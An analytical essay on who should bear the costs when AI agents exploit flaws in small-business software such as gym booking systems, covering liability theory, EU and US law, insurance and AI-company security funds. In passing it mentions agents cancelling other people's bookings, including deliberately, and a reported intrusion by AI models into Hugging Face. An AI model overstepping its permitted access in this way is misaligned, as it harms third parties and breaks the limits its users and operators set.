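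In a 2003 case in Venice, parents sued the Ministry of Education after their daughter fell against the glass wall of her school's gym and was badly hurt. The school fitted unbreakable glass only after the accident. The court held the ministry liable, partly because it was best placed to control the risk and could spread the cost among the school's users. The girl could have protected herself only by giving up gym class. Similarly, the member who lost a place on the Melbourne waitlist could have avoided the flaw only by not using the booking system.

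Rosenzweig (2013), in *Cybersecurity and the Least Cost Avoider*, applied the same idea to software after the writer Jane Chong argued that programmers take too few precautions. For a known flaw in rented software, the vendor is clearly the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost, because it has the code and can add the missing check.

### When both sides need an incentive

According to *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), this reasoning is limited because the idea of a least-cost avoider assumes that one party's precaution is enough to prevent the accident. That assumption holds for a known flaw that the vendor can remove, but less so for unknown flaws, because the vendor's tests will miss some of them and agents will sometimes misuse those.

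Shavell's model of accidents that two parties can help prevent has this total cost:

x + y + p(x,y)h

Here x and y are what the two parties spend on care, p is the probability of an accident and h is the harm it causes. The two parties in Shavell's model are the injurer and the victim, but the same sum applies to a vendor that tests its software and a model developer that trains its agent to respect limits. Suppose undiscovered flaws in the vendor's product would cause £50,000 of harm a year. Testing costs the vendor £5,000, training costs the developer £2,000, and each prevents 80% of the harm that would otherwise occur.

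| Who takes care | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | £0 | £50,000 | £50,000 |
| Vendor only | £5,000 | £10,000 | £15,000 |
| Developer only | £2,000 | £10,000 | £12,000 |
| Both | £7,000 | £2,000 | £9,000 |

The developer can reduce the harm more cheaply than the vendor, but the total cost is lowest when both take care. If a court made only the developer pay, the vendor would have no financial reason to test, and the total cost would be £3,000 higher.

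A negligence rule can give both parties a reason to take care. A party pays only if it took less care than the court requires, so each can avoid liability by doing its part. The court has to know how much testing or training is reasonable, whereas under strict liability it only has to measure the harm. A negligence rule also does little to limit how often people do something risky. A developer that met the standard would owe nothing for the harm its agent still caused, so it might promote the agent for more tasks than it would if it had to pay for that harm.

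Both rules depend on somebody suing, and few people will sue over a gym class. In one of Shavell's examples, an accident is certain to cost the victim 100 unless the injurer spends 1 on a precaution that cuts the chance of harm to 1%. Suing costs 200, so the victim won't sue, the injurer has no reason to take the precaution, and society loses 100. If the injurer knew the victim would sue, he would take the precaution, and the expected total cost would be only 4, including the rare lawsuit.

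Fines can create the same incentive without individual claims. Shavell notes that injurers still have the right reasons to be careful if they pay the state instead of the victim. American officials are showing some interest in agents' conduct. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about its models' intrusion into Hugging Face. But a fine doesn't return anyone's money, so a business would still have to refund its customers.

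### Fault, benefit and ability to pay

Calabresi and Shavell focus mostly on keeping total costs down. Many people would instead say that whoever did wrong should pay. On that view, a vendor that forgot a basic permission check should pay for the repair and the harm, and a user who told an agent to jump the queue by any means should pay part of the compensation.

Under a 1947 American court ruling, a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected loss, meaning the loss multiplied by its probability. By this definition, a vendor that may have been blameless when it wrote its software can later be at fault for leaving a flaw in place, even if the code hasn't changed. If misuse of the flaw used to cost customers £500 a year and AI agents raise that to £22,000, the vendor now has a duty to make a £20,000 repair that once looked wasteful.

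Another principle is that those who benefit from an activity should pay for its harms. The vendor collects fees, the gym saves on staff, the agent's user saves time and the model developer sells subscriptions. This is a reasonable basis for sharing the cost of ongoing defence, since all four gain if customers can trust booking systems and agents. It works less well for a repair, because only the vendor can make one. The person who loses a place gains nothing from an agent's work for someone else, so this principle gives no reason for that person to bear the loss.

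Charging those most able to pay would put most of the cost of repair on large AI companies and governments, which would have the money when it was needed. But a vendor that expects a richer company to pay has less reason to be careful, and the richer company may have had nothing to do with the flaw.

*Sharing Responsibility Instead of Allocating Blame* (Friedman, 2018) proposes dividing liability according to how much each party's actions raised the chance of the accident. The Melbourne cancellation required both a missing check and an agent that tried to cancel, so the vendor and somebody on the agent's side would each pay a share. Schneier makes a similar argument in *On Software Liabilities* (2024), as he did in 2003. He says that no single party should bear all the liability, whether the software vendor, the attacker or the owner of the network, but that in practice the owner bears all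 the cost. In the gym case, a customer bore the cost instead of the owner.

### Vendors

Charging vendors for repair would give them a financial reason to fix their code. In *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software*, Biczók, Romanosky and Liu (2025) attribute the poor quality of commercial software largely to the lack of such an incentive. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) reports that scholars have long hoped liability would provide it.

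The main worry is that strict liability could drive out small vendors. The £20,000 repair costs £10 per gym for a vendor with 2,000 gyms but £500 per gym for one with 40. If the small vendor closed, its gyms would probably move to a larger competitor. The gyms might get safer software, but they would have fewer products to choose from and might pay more.

This objection is stronger against a legal duty to repair every flaw than against strict liability, because a strictly liable vendor could pay for the harm instead of the repair when that was cheaper. At the high-case rate of about £11 per gym a year, the vendor with 40 gyms would owe about £440, which it could afford. Its larger competitor would owe about £22,000 and would have good reason to fix the flaw.

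Small vendors have more to fear from rare disasters and legal fees. A single leak of members' medical details could bankrupt a two-person company, and the victims might then get nothing. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive. A cap on liability would protect the vendor but leave victims with any loss above the cap. Compulsory insurance would therefore probably be better for both, if insurers offered it at a reasonable price.

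Liability could also cover only some flaws. The New Republic argues that lawmakers could hold vendors accountable without exposing them to lawsuits over every flaw. The magazine quotes the security writer Roger Grimes, who objects that every vendor would be liable, even one-person shops, because all software has bugs, and it calls this a straw man. A missing check on who owns a booking would be a good candidate for liability, since the mistake is well known and the vendor can test for it, but an obscure flaw in a component that thousands of companies use would not be.

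### Platforms and model developers

A platform's safe defaults can protect people like the man building a holiday-rental site with AI, who is in effect his own vendor. But the company running the platform can't know every business's rules, such as whether a guest's travel companion may cancel. If it had to pay for every mistake in its customers' apps, it would probably raise prices or refuse inexperienced users. It would be fairer for platforms to pay for unsafe defaults and for serious problems they detect but don't report, and for app owners to pay for mistakes about their own business's rules.

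The case for charging model developers is that their agents create a new risk from old flaws. Developers earn money from those agents and can use one update to make them more careful at every business. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, though companies that host and deploy their models may deserve a share. Ryan Calo, also a law professor, thinks courts that consider AI socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. Calo still expects negligence law to encourage better testing, as it has in computer security.

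Charging AI developers for repairs would reward vendors that neglected old flaws. A vendor that paid for testing in 2020 would get nothing, while a competitor that skipped it would get free repairs. Vendors might also postpone repairs in the hope of a subsidy. A flaw that lets in an AI agent could also have let in a human attacker, for whom the AI developer bears no responsibility.

Defenders of the charge can answer that neglect was sometimes reasonable before agents arrived, when the expected harm was lower than the cost of repair. A fund could also avoid most of the unfairness by paying for tests but not repairs, or by asking vendors that can afford it to match the money. A common fund would be simpler than separate bills, because negotiating how to split £20,000 among several developers for each of thousands of flaws would cost too much. Developers of freely available models would be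 hard to charge under either arrangement, since they may not know who uses their models.

Even with such a fund, an agent's developer should pay for the harm when the agent recognises that a booking belongs to someone else and cancels it anyway. The developer can reduce that behaviour directly, and vendors would still have to pay to repair the code.

### Agent users, small businesses and the public

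Users choose the task and can often prevent harm by telling the agent in a sentence or two what it may do. If they never paid for harm, they would have less reason to do this. But a user can't see a flaw in a gym's server, and in the middle case only one task in 200,000 leads to an incident, a risk too small to change most people's habits. It makes more sense to charge users who ask for something improper or ignore a warning, and to recover the rest of the cost through the price of the agent.

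There are good arguments for making the small business refund the customer first and letting it recover the money from the vendor. The business chooses the vendor and profits from the bookings. It also deals with the customer, so it can pay a refund within minutes, while a vendor or an AI company would first want to investigate. If small businesses never lost money over bad software, they would have little reason to ask vendors about the quality of their software.

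They don't justify making the business pay for the repair, as the £6 million example shows. The business also didn't create the new risk. A gym that chose a reputable vendor in 2019 did nothing to spread agents and may not benefit from them. The gym can change its own locks, so it is reasonable for it to pay for them even though it didn't create burglars, but only the vendor can change the booking software.

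The public has an interest because the losses are scattered among customers who will never organise or sue. Public money could also pay for repairs to software whose maker has gone out of business. Critics usually object that taxpayers would cover costs that profitable vendors should pay. Governments can limit this by paying for inspection and leaving any vendor that still exists to pay for repairs. If a country had 500 vendors of booking software, testing each vendor's product at £3,000 would cost £1.5 million, a quarter of what the gyms in the example would spend on testing one product.

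### Duties to sell secure software

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the most important recent law on who pays for repair. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes the law's aim as getting manufacturers to keep security in mind throughout a product's life. They must sell products with secure default settings and, in most cases, provide free security updates for at least five years. The law therefore makes the vendor responsible for repair and much of continuing defence.

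According to the law firm CMS, the Act sorts products into three tiers that determine how demanding compliance will be. A booking app would probably fall into the lowest tier, where vendors may assess their own products. Self-assessment keeps costs down for small vendors, but a vendor could approve its software without knowing that a security check is missing.

The Act doesn't cover browser-only services, so it may leave out part of the long tail. DLA Piper (2026) notes that other EU rules, such as the NIS2 directive on network security, already cover these services. But NIS2 generally exempts small companies, so a small vendor could fall outside both laws. The holiday-home owner probably has no duties under the Act either, because he isn't selling software.

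The US government's 2023 cybersecurity strategy proposed making companies liable if they don't take reasonable precautions to secure their software. It also proposed a *safe harbour*, which would protect companies from liability if they followed recognised practices. A safe harbour can address the worry about small vendors, because they would know in advance what they had to do to avoid liability.

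Texas has had a narrower safe harbour since September 2025. Under Senate Bill 2610, businesses with fewer than 250 employees don't have to pay exemplary damages, which are meant as punishment, after a data breach if they maintained a security programme suited to their size. Victims can still claim their actual losses. For firms with fewer than 20 employees, simple measures such as password rules and staff training are enough. The law covers both gyms and small vendors, but password rules won't reveal a missing permission check. A safe harbour for vendors would do more for customers if it required vendors to test that one customer can't change another's records and to repair serious flaws by a deadline.

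### Insurance

Insurers could make vendors pay even when individual victims don't sue. Subrogation lets an insurer that has paid a claim recover the money from whoever caused the loss. *Software Liability and Insurance* (Woods, 2024) argues that if the law allows subrogation, insurers could bring unique evidence and legal strategies to cases against vendors. An insurer that covered 200 gyms using the same software could combine their losses into one case.

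This would help only where the gym itself had lost money and was insured. If a member loses a place in a class and the gym loses nothing, the insurer has no claim to pay and nothing to recover. Insurance for the vendor would be more useful. Shavell's analysis suggests that this insurance need not make vendors careless if the insurer can see how careful they are and adjust the price. An insurer could charge less if a vendor showed recent tests of its permission checks. Insurers might find checking and adjusting prices too much trouble for a vendor with 40 gyms, unless a trade association arranged cover for many vendors together.

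### Free scans and repair funds

AI companies have promised a lot of help, mostly access to their own models. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announces the largest commitment, which OpenAI aims to spend within six months, starting in the United States. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describe credits for using Anthropic's models. The Linux Foundation (2026) also announced cash grants from seven organizations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

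Some programmes offer a service instead. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which sends maintainers AI-written reports that no person has checked. OpenUK describes OpenAI's Patch the Planet, in which paid researchers work on flaws until they are repaired.

| Source | Support | Intended for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on Daybreak | $1 billion in subsidized access, training and technical help | Utilities, local government, community banks, nonprofits, open-source maintainers and others with few security resources |
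| Linux Foundation, on Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations | Large technology companies and open-source projects |
| Anthropic, on its Defender Advantage Fund | $35 million in credits | Organizations that help secure open-source software |
| Linux Foundation, on its March grants | $12.5 million | Open-source security |
| Pogorelec, on OSS Scanner | Free scans | Established open-source projects that can handle more reports |
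| OpenUK, on Patch the Planet | Paid researchers | More than 30 open-source projects |

Credits and subsidized access account for more than $1.1 billion of this, compared with about $17 million in donations and grants. Credits can pay for searching the code, but not for a developer to check the results and test a repair. Credits also probably cost the AI companies less than their face value.

None of these programmes is aimed at a small company that sells booking software. Such a company might count as an organization with limited security resources under OpenAI's programme, but *Apply for Daybreak access credits* mentions only critical infrastructure, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, and says that applying guarantees nothing. A nonprofit gym could apply, but it doesn't have its vendor's code. Vendors with an Enterprise plan can have Anthropic's strongest model scan code they own,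 at normal usage charges. A WordPress booking plugin with public code might qualify for a free scan if it were widely used, which excludes most niche products. Small businesses still benefit indirectly, because their vendors build on the open-source components that these programmes protect.

The scans seem accurate. Pogorelec reports that outside testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version of OSS Scanner and judged only one invalid, although 11 others duplicated other findings or known problems. Repairs lag far behind reports. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew that 629 of the flaws (12%) had been repaired. Some of the reports were recent, so the share should rise. Most flaws on Anthropic's public list are errors in how programs handle memory, and few are authorization flaws.

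The Atlantic Council argues that AI companies whose tools produce large numbers of reports must help open-source projects deal with them, and calls the March grants a real start. Patch the Planet comes closest to paying for the repairs themselves, and an early five-day effort produced dozens of finished fixes. OpenUK considers the programme small compared with OpenAI's commercial offers. A similar programme for booking software would need vendors to give the researchers access to their privately owned code. It is also unclear why a profitable vendor should get the help for free.

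### Public support

Governments have mostly offered small businesses advice. ASD's notice on the gym case, for example, imposes no duty on developers or agent users and provides no money. Many owners may never see such advice, since only 36% of the small businesses in auDA's survey said they would go to a government website for security information.

Government security tests of the most widely used booking products would protect gyms whose owners never read the guidance. The government would need each vendor's permission or a legal power to inspect the products, and a deadline for vendors to fix the flaws it finds.
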